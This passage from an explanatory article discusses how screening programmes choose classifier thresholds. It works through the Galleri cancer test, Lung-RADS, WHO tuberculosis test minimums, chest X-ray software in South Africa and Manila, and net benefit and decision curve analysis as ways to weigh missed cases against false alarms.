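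Supporters of the test also cite the fall in the ratio for stage III and IV diagnoses, from 1.19 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third, though all three intervals include 1. Some of this trend would appear even if the test only made diagnoses earlier. Finding a stage III cancer in the first round instead of the second raises the first ratio and lowers the second without preventing a late-stage diagnosis. The total over all three rounds is a fairer measure of the results so far, although it still includes some cancers that would otherwise have been found after counting ended.

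If a test finds a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, the combined count of stage III and IV cancers does not change, even though the patient may have a better chance of cure. Sasieni and colleagues list this as a limitation. But the trial would not have been a clear success with stage IV alone as the endpoint either, since the confidence interval reached 1.00. The team also plans to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visit, although the trial is probably too small to detect a difference.

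The missed endpoint is therefore fairly strong evidence that Galleri, at its current threshold, does not deliver the benefit its developers projected, at least over the first few years. It is much weaker evidence against high thresholds in general, because the trial used only one threshold and a lower one might have detected few additional early cancers. The trial does show that good precision is not enough to reduce late-stage diagnoses. These did not fall, even though Galleri's precision was about twice that of breast screening in England and higher than the 43.1% in its own first PATHFINDER study.

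### Can a negative result do harm?

False reassurance is a particular risk with a precision-first test because many people with the disease get a negative result. They may then ignore symptoms or skip other screening. At the panel meeting, the FDA's chief reviewer pointed out that Galleri had missed two of every three cancers diagnosed in the following year. Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research warned that people with symptoms might delay "just a little bit", which could be deadly.

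A negative result from Galleri carries little information. Before a test, a person in the trial had about a 1.55% chance of a cancer diagnosis within the year, and after a negative result the chance was still 1.08%. Neal and colleagues report this as a negative predictive value of 98.92%, the share of people with a negative result who had no cancer diagnosis that year. That share would have been 98.45% if the test had flagged nobody. Even if recall rose to 50% with no loss of specificity, the chance of a cancer diagnosis after a negative result would be about 0.8%.

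The trial could not measure this harm properly because the nurses did not pass on negative results. Someone who heard nothing might have tested negative or been in the group whose blood was stored. The fall in emergency diagnoses therefore occurred among people who had not been told they were clear, and it may be smaller in ordinary use.

Participants in PATHFINDER 2 who received negative results were advised not to take them as proof that they had no cancer. The researchers will track for three years whether participants attend other screening. Nabavizadeh and colleagues argue that most missed cancers were either at stage I or of a type that has its own recommended screening, so doctors could still find them in other ways. This argument is reasonable for breast cancer, as long as women continue to have mammograms, but less convincing for pancreatic or ovarian cancer, which have no recommended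 screening and for which a test like Galleri would be most useful.

### What happened when lung screening raised its threshold?

Researchers have compared two thresholds on the same lung screening scans. The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) offered three yearly CT scans or chest X-rays to about 53,000 Americans who were current or former heavy smokers. A CT scan was positive if it showed a nodule, a small spot in the lung, at least 4 millimetres across. About a quarter of the CT scans were positive, and more than 96% of those were false alarms, but the CT group had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer than the X-ray group.

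In 2014 the American College of Radiology published Lung-RADS, a set of rules for reading these scans. It raised the minimum size for a solid nodule to count as positive on a first scan to 6 millimetres. On later scans, most nodules that had not grown no longer counted as positive, while new solid ones counted if they were at least 4 millimetres. People with smaller or unchanged nodules return for their next yearly scan.

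Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial*, applied the new rules to the trial's records.

| Measure | First scan, NLST rule | First scan, Lung-RADS | Later scans, NLST rule | Later scans, Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among people without lung cancer | 26.6% | 12.8% | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 78.6% |

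Lung cancer was present at about 1.1% of first scans. At that rate, Lung-RADS would avoid about 1,365 false alarms per 10,000 people and miss about 9.5 more cancers, or roughly 140 false alarms avoided per extra missed cancer. On later scans, with cancer present at about 0.8%, it would avoid about 1,640 false alarms and miss 12.6 more cancers, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Precision would rise from about 4% to 7% on first scans and 11% on later ones. Both figures are still far below Galleri's precision, so Lung-RADS is a much milder case of putting precision first.

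A programme should keep the old rule only if it would accept more than 130 to 140 false alarms to find one more cancer at that scan. Most breast programmes would accept far fewer, but a false alarm in lung screening usually leads to another scan rather than a biopsy, so a higher limit is defensible there.

The missed cases are also less serious than they sound, if people keep coming back for screening. Someone with a 5-millimetre cancer would have another scan a year later, when the nodule would probably have grown enough to count as a positive result. The harm is a delay of up to a year, which may matter a great deal for a fast-growing tumour and very little for a slow one. Pinsky and colleagues worked from old records, so they could not show how many of these people would have died because of the delay.

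McKee, Regis and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of ACR Lung-RADS in a Clinical CT Lung Screening Program*, found a similar gain at an American hospital, where Lung-RADS cut the share of positive first scans from 27.6% to 10.6% and raised precision from 6.9% to 17.3%. They found no missed cancers among the 152 people whose scans were reclassified from positive to negative and who had more than a year of follow-up. This is weak reassurance, because the NLST figures predict only about one missed cancer in a group that size.

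NELSON, a lung screening trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, provides better evidence that strict rules can work. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (de Koning, van der Aalst et al., 2020) reports that radiologists referred people after only 2.1% of scans, yet men offered screening had 24% fewer deaths from lung cancer after ten years than men who were not. The trial differed from NLST in too many ways to isolate the effect of the threshold. One difference was that NELSON had a middle category for uncertain nodules. The 9.2% of those screened who fell into it returned for an extra scan, usually within a few months, to see whether the nodule had grown. Galleri has no such category, so a person who scores just below the threshold gets the same negative result as someone with no signal.

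## What is gained and lost when recall comes first?

Putting recall first finds more of the people who have the disease, but finding the last few cases produces many false alarms. These false alarms are easiest to accept when a missed case endangers other people as well as the patient, and when the follow-up test is cheap and safe. Tuberculosis screening meets both conditions. Even so, in a South African study, software that found 90% of tuberculosis cases also flagged 55% of people without the disease.

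### How does a minimum-recall rule work?

Flagging everyone gives 100% recall, so programmes that put recall first usually set a minimum, such as 90%, and choose the classifier with the highest specificity among those that reach it. If the classifiers produce scores, developers first lower each classifier's threshold until recall reaches the minimum. For Galleri, GRAIL instead fixed the false-alarm rate and then maximised recall.

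If a classifier must meet a strict minimum recall, a tiny difference in recall can decide which one is chosen. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have the disease. One test has 90% recall and 60% specificity, and another has 89% recall and 80% specificity. The first finds one more case and gives 1,980 more false alarms, but a 90% minimum for recall would select it over the second.

It is also hard to tell whether a test meets the minimum recall when the disease is rare. The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for tuberculosis programmes, calculates that a study needs 138 confirmed cases to estimate a recall of 90% to within five percentage points. If one person in 200 has tuberculosis, researchers would have to screen 27,600 people to find that many. Even then, if the minimum were 90% and a test's true recall were exactly that, its measured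 recall would fall below the minimum in roughly half of such studies.

### What does WHO require of tuberculosis screening tests?

Tuberculosis is a curable infection that usually affects the lungs and spreads through the air. According to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), about 10.8 million people developed it in 2023, and health services did not detect 2.6 million of them. In national surveys, about half the people found to have the disease reported no symptoms, so waiting for patients to seek care misses many who could infect others.

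Many programmes screen for tuberculosis with chest X-rays, which software can score for signs of the disease. People whose X-rays score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test, often Xpert.

According to WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease*, the minimums set in 2014 for the screening step were 90% recall and 70% specificity. Researchers still often judge software by those figures, but in August 2025 WHO replaced them with separate minimums for three types of test. The last two columns show WHO's modelled results for 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis.

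| Type of test | Minimum recall | Minimum specificity | People sent for diagnostic tests | Cases diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone, high recall and specificity | 90% | 80% | 200 | 8 |
| Used with a second screening test | 90% | 60% | 125 | 6 |
| Used alone, high specificity | 60% | 98% | 25 | 5 |

WHO worked backwards from two aims. Screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of cases, and about 5% of the people sent for diagnostic tests should have tuberculosis. The second aim limits false alarms to about 19 per case on average. WHO chose it partly because diagnostic tests usually cost more than screening tests. It also chose it because researchers evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups where about one person in 20 had tuberculosis, and a positive result is less trustworthy where the disease is rarer.

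The 2014 figures were for a test to sort patients, many of whom were already seeking care. In a community where 1% of people have tuberculosis, 90% recall and 70% specificity would give 2.9% precision. Raising specificity to 80% would increase precision to 4.3%, still slightly short of WHO's 5%. For communities where one person in 400 has the disease, WHO prefers that a test used alone have 95% recall and 95% specificity.

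The high-specificity test is an exception to putting recall first, and WHO accepts that screening with it would find only half of all cases. The justification is that a cheap, portable test could reach people whom X-ray vans do not. For example, a test with 60% recall that reaches 90% of a district flags 54% of the district's cases, while one with 90% recall that reaches half the district flags 45%.

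The minimums also depended on judgement. WHO's expert group first considered 50% specificity for the test used with a second one, and 50% recall for the high-specificity test. Only 72% and 68% of the experts agreed, short of the 80% needed for consensus, so the group raised both minimums to 60%.

### How well did X-ray software do in South Africa?

Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested CAD4TB version 7, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100. They pooled data from five community screening studies and compared 501 people who had confirmed tuberculosis with 938 who did not. The table shows false alarms for a group of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. Its last column compares each threshold with the one above it.

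| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.1% | 89.7% | about 1,020 | |
| 24 | 76.2% | 70.6% | about 2,910 | about 130 |
| 17 | 80.2% | 64.6% | about 3,500 | about 150 |
| 10 | 85.4% | 54.1% | about 4,540 | about 200 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% | about 5,460 | about 180 |

At 90% recall, the software's specificity was far below the 70% that WHO required in 2014 and below both 2025 minimums for tests with 90% recall. At the manufacturer's threshold of 50, the software had enough recall for the high-specificity category, but its specificity was 89.7%, below the required 98%. When expert readers counted any abnormality as positive, their recall was 85.6% and their specificity was 49.8%, slightly worse than the software at a threshold of 10.

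The study probably underestimates specificity in ordinary screening, because its comparison group came from people with symptoms, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray and left out 31,704 others who had screened negative. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, included everyone screened at sites in Uganda and estimated that a different program, qXR, had 89.9% recall and 83.6% specificity at a low threshold. That is almost exactly WHO's minimum for a test used alone. However, the recall estimate depends on an assumption about people with low scores, who had no sputum test, and it fell to 74.5% under a more pessimistic assumption.

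In *AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding*, Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues (2025) report that software exceeded WHO's minimum in community screening in Tamil Nadu, India. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

In South Africa, the software was less accurate for some of the people who most needed it. AUROC was 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in those without it. It was 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in those with symptoms, and 57% of the people with tuberculosis in the study had no symptoms. AUROC was also lower in people over 55 and in those who had previously had tuberculosis. A classifier can therefore meet a minimum recall overall but fall below it in an important group. A programme could set a lower threshold for such groups, but this would produce more false alarms.

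The cases that the software missed may have been less infectious than average. Scott and colleagues identified 44 people who were probably infectious, and the software flagged all of them at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and one of the signs of infectiousness was a lung cavity on the X-ray, which made these cases easier for the software to recognise.

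### Is the cheapest threshold per case the best one?

Scott and colleagues also estimated what each threshold would cost in a population of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. They compared using the software first to giving everyone an Xpert test.

| Who gets an Xpert test | Xpert tests | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Total cost | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
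| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $305,338 | $4,698 |
| Score of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $220,036 | $3,745 |
| Score of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $145,636 | $2,940 |
| Score of 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $89,086 | $2,207 |

Using the software cut the cost per case found by 20% to 53%, but it found fewer cases, and the largest saving came at the threshold that found the fewest. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 24 finds 10 more cases at about $5,700 each. Lowering it from 24 to 5 finds another nine at about $8,300 each, and testing everyone finds the last six at about $14,200 each. A health service should compare these extra costs with the value of finding another case. Choosing the threshold with the lowest average cost per case would leave 60 of the 100 cases undiagnosed.

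The table also shows why WHO wants about 5% of the people sent for diagnostic tests to have tuberculosis. At a threshold of 5, 1.6% of those flagged have it, and Xpert gives 109 wrong diagnoses and 59 correct ones. At a threshold of 50, 5.7% have it, and correct diagnoses outnumber wrong ones by two to one. Someone wrongly diagnosed may take antibiotics needlessly for months.

These estimates undervalue recall in one respect, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge, because the model leaves out the people whom undiagnosed patients infect.

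### How did a project in Manila choose its threshold?

A screening project in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, chose its threshold based mainly on how many sputum tests the laboratory could do. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières introduced CAD4TB version 7 there in late 2022.

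Before the project used the software, its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the software on the same X-rays and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same number. They started slightly lower, at 25, to favour recall.

The laboratory could handle about 30 referrals a day from the software, and the project screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. In the first two weeks, it referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, they found that only 7 of the 473 sputum samples from people scoring 28 to 31 had been positive, and they raised the threshold to 32.

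By the team's calculation, a threshold of 32 instead of 28 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven cases, avoiding about 56 false alarms for each missed case. The team considered the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 unacceptable because it would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, avoiding about 17 false alarms for each missed case.

The team never said how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case, but its choices suggest a range. It kept the threshold at 32, although raising it to 34 would have avoided about 29 false alarms for each additional case missed. It therefore seems to have been willing to accept about 30 false alarms to find one more case, but not 56. These figures are rough because only a few cases separate neighbouring thresholds.

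After the threshold rose from 28 to 32, the share of screened people with a positive Xpert result fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The higher threshold probably explains little of this fall, because missing seven cases among the nearly 8,000 people screened at 28 would lower the share by only about 0.1 percentage points. Tuberculosis was probably less common among the people screened later.

A minimum recall of 90% might have been impossible to meet in Tondo. In the South African study, the same version of the software needed a threshold of 5 to reach 90% recall, and its recall was 76% at a threshold of 24. Recall in Tondo is unknown because most people who scored below the threshold had no sputum test, but a threshold of 5 would have produced far more samples than the laboratory could process.

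Overloading the laboratory could also have reduced the number of people treated. Many residents of Tondo move often for work, and a staff member warned that if results came slowly, "people will just move". But the project was able to add some laboratory capacity by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring technicians to run them. Some staff at first resisted giving up any recall, but accepted the higher threshold after seeing how few cases it would miss.

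### How much harm do false alarms do?

In tuberculosis screening, a false alarm usually means giving a sputum sample and waiting for the result. In cancer screening, it can mean an invasive procedure or even surgery, as it did for some people in PATHFINDER 2.

American breast screening programmes give about 90 false alarms per 1,000 screens, compared with about 15 in the AI-supported group of the MASAI trial. Their average recall, the share of cancers they detect, is about six percentage points higher. If 7.7 women in every 1,000 have cancer, as in MASAI, the American programmes would find about half a cancer more per 1,000 women, with roughly 150 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

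This comparison is rough and may favour the American programmes. MASAI counted missed cancers over a longer period after each screen, which lowers its recall, so the real difference could be smaller.

The gap in false alarms widens over repeated screens. If each result were independent, a woman without cancer would have about a 61% chance of at least one false alarm in ten yearly American screens, compared with about 7% in five screens at MASAI's false-alarm rate.

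False alarms cause anxiety and can also make a programme miss some future cases. In the analysis of 3.5 million screenings, women were 16 percentage points less likely to return after a false alarm with an early repeat check than after a correct negative result. If the false alarms caused the whole difference, 1,000 such false alarms would keep 160 women from their next screen. At the English detection rate of 9 per 1,000, that screen would have found cancer in one or two of them.

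False alarms can undo part of the gain in recall, though usually a small part, because some women do not return for screening after one. If a lower threshold finds one extra cancer for every 20 false alarms, the gain far exceeds this loss, which would cancel it out only at about 700 false alarms per extra cancer.

Crowded clinics are a more immediate problem. If England's breast screening programme called back 9% to 10% of women, as American programmes do, it would need appointments for about 200,000 women a year instead of about 69,000, and women with cancer would wait in the same queue.

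### When is specificity too low to be useful?

When recall comes first, most positive results can be false. DermaSensor, a handheld device for checking suspicious skin lesions, had a recall of 95.5%, a specificity of 20.7% and a precision of 16.6%, so about one in six positive results was correct. Such devices are not screening tools, because a doctor or patient has already noticed the lesion.

Those figures imply that about 14% of the lesions were cancerous. Of 1,000 such lesions, the device would flag 816, including 136 of the 142 cancers. A positive result would raise the chance of cancer only from 14% to 17%.

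The device is more useful for ruling cancer out. Compared with referring every lesion, it would avoid about 178 unnecessary referrals and miss about six cancers, so about one in 29 of the lesions it cleared would be cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long patients wait for a specialist and whether someone checks the lesion again after a negative result.

MelaFind, an earlier device for lesions that might be melanoma, also had very low specificity, and its maker withdrew it from the market. A device that flags nearly every lesion a doctor already suspects gives the doctor little new information.

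DermaSensor would be a poor choice for screening every mole. In the ISIC competition's test set, where about one lesion in 1,100 was cancerous, a device with DermaSensor's recall and specificity would flag about 900 lesions for each cancer it found. The winning ISIC model flagged about 98 per cancer found, at 90% recall. A minimum recall of 95% would not by itself rule out DermaSensor, so a target such as WHO's also needs a minimum specificity.

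### Does a minimum recall mean the same thing everywhere?

Van Calster and colleagues object that the same minimum recall implies different trade-offs between false alarms and cases found in different populations. In the South African results, for example, lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 raises recall from 85% to 90%. The table shows how many false alarms this adds per extra case found if recall and specificity do not change with prevalence.

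| Share of people with tuberculosis | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 35 |
| 1% | about 180 |
| 0.25% | about 730 |

A programme that accepts up to 50 false alarms for each extra case it finds should lower the threshold in the first population but not in the other two. Requiring at least 90% recall would make it lower the threshold in all three, even though an undiagnosed case and an unnecessary sputum test may do the same harm in each population.

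The objection also applies to choosing between models. If the minimum recall is 90%, a programme with a weak model has to accept a huge number of false alarms to reach it. When the model is strong, the rule gives the programme no reason to go beyond 90%, even if it could find the next few cases with very few extra false alarms.

WHO's 5% aim is a partial answer, because it requires higher specificity where tuberculosis is rarer. But it limits only the average number of false alarms per case found. At 1% prevalence in the South African data, a threshold of 50 gives about 16 false alarms per case found, within the aim's limit of 19. Lowering the threshold to 24 adds about 130 false alarms for each further case found.

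Sung and colleagues set thresholds more directly, so that people just above the threshold for their group all had about the same chance of a positive Xpert result. They chose 2%, or 50 tests for each positive result. On qXR's scale from 0 to 1, the threshold was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 or over, who often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons.

These thresholds achieved 76.9% recall, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold with the same specificity. The gain is small, and the evidence for it is borderline. A stronger argument for the method is that it treats people with the same risk alike, whereas requiring 90% recall in every group would not. Net benefit also uses a stated exchange rate, but uses it to compare whole classifiers.

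Supporters of a minimum recall requirement can reply that it is simple to specify, check and enforce. A manufacturer that sells software in 50 countries cannot know how many false alarms each would accept, but it can report recall and specificity on a shared set of X-rays. Countries also do not have to agree on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six programs met WHO's performance standards after an independent evaluation. Under a draft specification (2024), WHO would audit products that meet minimum requirements and remove any that later fail to comply from its approved list.

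Specifying recall also protects programmes from changes in the software. In preliminary results cited by the Stop TB Partnership, recall at a threshold of 50 was 97% for version 6 of CAD4TB and 90% for version 7. A contract requiring 95% recall would have forced the programme to choose a new threshold for version 7, rather than accept the drop as a contract fixing the threshold at 50 would have allowed.

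The reply is convincing for deciding which products a country may buy, because a buyer needs one standard for all manufacturers. It is much weaker for setting the threshold in a particular place. A country can require 90% recall on a shared set of X-rays and still let each programme choose its own threshold, based on how many extra tests it takes to find one more case.

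## How can the harms of missed disease and false alarms be built into the choice?

A programme can decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case, then choose the classifier that performs best at that ratio. Medical researchers usually use net benefit for this, which counts the cases a classifier finds and subtracts a fraction of a case for each false alarm. People may disagree about the ratio, but a rough range is often enough to choose a classifier.

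### How does net benefit work?

Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For n people and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold, t, is the risk at which the expected good of calling a person back equals the expected harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the reasoning. Suppose finding a case brings a gain of G and a false alarm causes a loss of L. Calling back someone with risk p then brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. These are equal when p = t, so L / G = t / (1 − t). The formula weights false alarms by this fraction. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is one ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

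In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) compare this to working out the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert one currency into the other before subtracting.

The table applies the formula to classifiers A, B and C from the earlier example and gives net benefit in cases per 100,000 people. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

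| Threshold | False alarms accepted per case | A | B | C | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 400 | 599 | 895 | 901 |
| 5% | 19 | 389 | 574 | 637 | −4,211 |
| 10% | 9 | 378 | 544 | 344 | −10,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 200 | 100 | −4,100 | −98,000 |

B finds 600 cases with 500 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the false alarms offset the benefit of finding about 56 cases, so B is as good as a classifier that finds 544 cases with no false alarms.

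C is the best of the three at a threshold of 5%, B at 10% and A at 50%. C beats B only if the programme would accept more than 15 false alarms per extra case found, which means a threshold below 6.25%. B beats A if the programme would accept more than 1.5, which means a threshold below 40%. A programme can therefore choose B with only a rough idea of how many false alarms it would accept per extra case, since B is best for any number between 1.5 and 15.

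At a threshold of 50%, a false alarm cancels out a whole case, and net benefit ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each classifier and two more for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. The highest line at the programme's threshold shows the option with the greatest net benefit. The line for flagging nobody is flat at zero. The line for flagging everyone starts at the prevalence and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the prevalence.

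Flagging everyone is rarely sensible in a screened population with 1% prevalence. It would find the 100 cases that C misses, but would add 940 false alarms for each one. It makes more sense when an earlier test has already picked out people at higher risk.

Vickers and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 100 men who have high levels of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Doctors would normally offer all of them a biopsy, but only 25 have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A new marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 with high-grade cancer. Offering biopsies only to the flagged men would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three high-grade cancers, so about eight biopsies would be avoided for each cancer missed.

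At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7 cases per 100 men, and using the marker has 16.4. At 20%, biopsying everyone has 6.3 and using the marker has 9.5. The marker is therefore useful only to doctors and patients whose threshold is above about 11%, which they could not have worked out from its recall of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

If a model predicts each person's risk, researchers use t twice at each point on the curve, once to decide whom to flag and once to weigh the false alarms. They should decide which thresholds are reasonable before checking how the model performs at them. Using t for both purposes can lead to a mistake that Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe as frequent. Some researchers see that a model does best at thresholds of 30% to 40% and conclude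 that patients should be treated if their risk is above that level. But the model's performance at 35% doesn't show whether a 35% risk is the right point to start treatment.

### Precision as a minimum

Precision has a useful role here as a minimum. Net benefit can also be written as

net benefit = share of people flagged × (precision − t) / (1 − t)

Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* that a classifier's net benefit is positive exactly when its precision is higher than the threshold. A programme that accepts up to nine false alarms per case found has a threshold of 10%, so it should reject any classifier with a precision below 10%, because flagging nobody would be better.

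A classifier can pass this test without being the best choice. C has a precision of 15%, so it passes at a threshold of 10%, but it has a lower net benefit than A or B. It flags 4,800 more people than B and finds 300 more cases, a rate of 6.25%, which is below the threshold. The programme should apply the minimum precision to each additional group it considers flagging, as well as to everyone flagged.

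Hoessly shows that a similar rule applies to the people a classifier clears. Using the classifier is better than flagging everyone exactly when the share of cleared people who have the disease is below the threshold. For DermaSensor, the skin device described earlier, about 3.5% of cleared lesions were cancerous and precision was 16.6%. The doctor's threshold must therefore be between 3.5% and 16.6% for the device to be better than both referring every suspicious lesion and referring none. A doctor who would refer any lesion with a 2% risk of cancer would do better to refer them all than to use the device.

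### When a clinic has a fixed number of places

If a clinic has a fixed number of places and will fill them all, every classifier flags the same number of people, so precision and recall no longer conflict. With K places and P cases among the people screened, precision is TP / K and recall is TP / P, so both depend only on TP, the number of cases the classifier finds. Flores and colleagues show that the classifier that finds the most cases also does the least total harm, whatever the exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms.

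The result assumes that at least K people have a high enough risk to benefit from follow-up. If the clinic has 6,000 places but only 2,000 people are above the threshold, filling the other 4,000 places would do more harm than good. The tuberculosis project in Manila first set its threshold to suit the laboratory, then raised it after finding that very few people just above it had the disease.

The programme still has to decide how many places to provide. In the earlier example, model X found 600 cases among the 1,000 people it scored highest, and model Y found 900 among its top 6,000. Expanding the clinic from 1,000 places to 6,000 and switching to Y would find 300 more cases but add 4,700 false alarms, or about 16 for each extra case. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the programme needs to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case.

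### Where does the exchange rate come from?

Researchers can ask doctors how many people they would be willing to test to find one case. Vickers and colleagues (2016) describe a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which implies a risk threshold of 10%. Some of the urologist's colleagues might do a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. But the urologist says nobody should have one at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The reasonable range of thresholds is therefore 5% to 20%, or between 19 and 4 false alarms per case.

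ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, is used to help decide whether a woman should have advanced or conservative surgery. According to Van Calster and colleagues, guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%, but discussions with clinicians from different countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. A surgeon who chooses 5% would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, while a surgeon who chooses 40% would accept only 1.5.

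The range of thresholds depends heavily on what happens after a positive result. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold of 2% or 3% too low for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

Evidence about treatment can also help set the threshold. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. The drug does more good than harm only in people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Likewise, the more a patient gains from early diagnosis, the lower the screening threshold should be.

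Patients' choices also show how they weigh missed disease against false alarms. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20% regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. Even so, Vickers and colleagues argue that patients need not help set the range of risk thresholds for a study, because doctors can make it wide enough to cover different preferences.

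That is reasonable for prostate biopsy, where each man can discuss the decision with his doctor. It is less convincing for a screening programme that applies one threshold to everyone. The people invited are mostly healthy, and their doctors may misjudge how many false alarms these people would accept.

### What if people disagree?

The exchange rate between missed disease and false alarms is a value judgement, so people will disagree about it, but the disagreement often doesn't affect the choice. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so surgeons who preferred different thresholds in that range all had reason to use it.

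Disagreement about the threshold does matter when the net benefit lines cross within the reasonable range, as those of B and C do between 5% and 10%. Net benefit cannot settle whether finding 300 more cases is worth 4,500 more false alarms, but it makes clear that this is the question in dispute.

If one model has to serve people with different thresholds, developers can average its performance over a range of thresholds. The Brier score is in effect such an average over every threshold from 0% to 100%, but critics have objected that this includes thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues propose limiting the range. For a range of 5% to 20%, they raise every predicted risk below 5% to 5% and lower every risk above 20% to 20%. People with predicted risks of 30% and 90% would both be flagged at any threshold in this range, so the difference between them should not affect the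 score. Flores and colleagues then score the adjusted predictions and subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.

They tested this on a simulated example from the critics' paper, in which 20% of people have the disease. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefit are better.

| Rule | Brier score, all thresholds | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
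| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Flag nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The highly sensitive test has the highest net benefit at a threshold of 5%. The ordinary Brier score ranks it below flagging nobody, while the limited version ranks it first.

The limits also changed which model scored best in real data on breast cancer risk. Doctors can offer women at high risk the drug tamoxifen to prevent the disease, but recommended risk thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. These correspond to treating about 59 and 32 women unnecessarily for each one who would develop cancer. Flores and colleagues compared four models, and one adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score but the best score within that range. None of the four was good at distinguishing women who would develop cancer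 from those who would not, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61.

Average net benefit still depends on the range of thresholds chosen. B has a higher average than C over thresholds from 5% to 10%, but C has a slightly higher average from 2% to 10%.

The choice also depends on how the average weighs different thresholds, according to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025). Net benefit and the loss that underlies the Brier score always prefer the same model at any single threshold, but they can disagree when averaged. Net benefit gives a detected case the same value at every threshold. That may be wrong in prostate screening, where younger men may have a lower threshold because they have more years of life to gain. If two classifiers' lines cross, a programme that uses one threshold should choose that threshold and compare the classifiers there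 instead of averaging.

### Does poor calibration distort the result?

An otherwise good model can have a low net benefit if its predicted risks are wrong. If every predicted risk were a tenth of the true risk, a man with a 40% risk of cancer would have a predicted risk of 4% and would not have a biopsy at a threshold of 10%.

Hoessly explains how overstating and understating risk both do harm. A model that overstates risk flags too many healthy people, and its precision can fall below the threshold, which makes it worse than flagging nobody. A model that understates risk clears too many people with the disease and can be worse than flagging everyone. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues cites a real prostate model that understated risk and had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man in the study.

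If doctors would use the predicted risks as they are, this penalty is fair, because patients would suffer the consequences. But if the programme could correct the risks first, the penalty might lead it to reject the better model for a fault that is easy to fix. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a line to the decision curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. Developers can also recalibrate all the models on one set of data and compare them on another.

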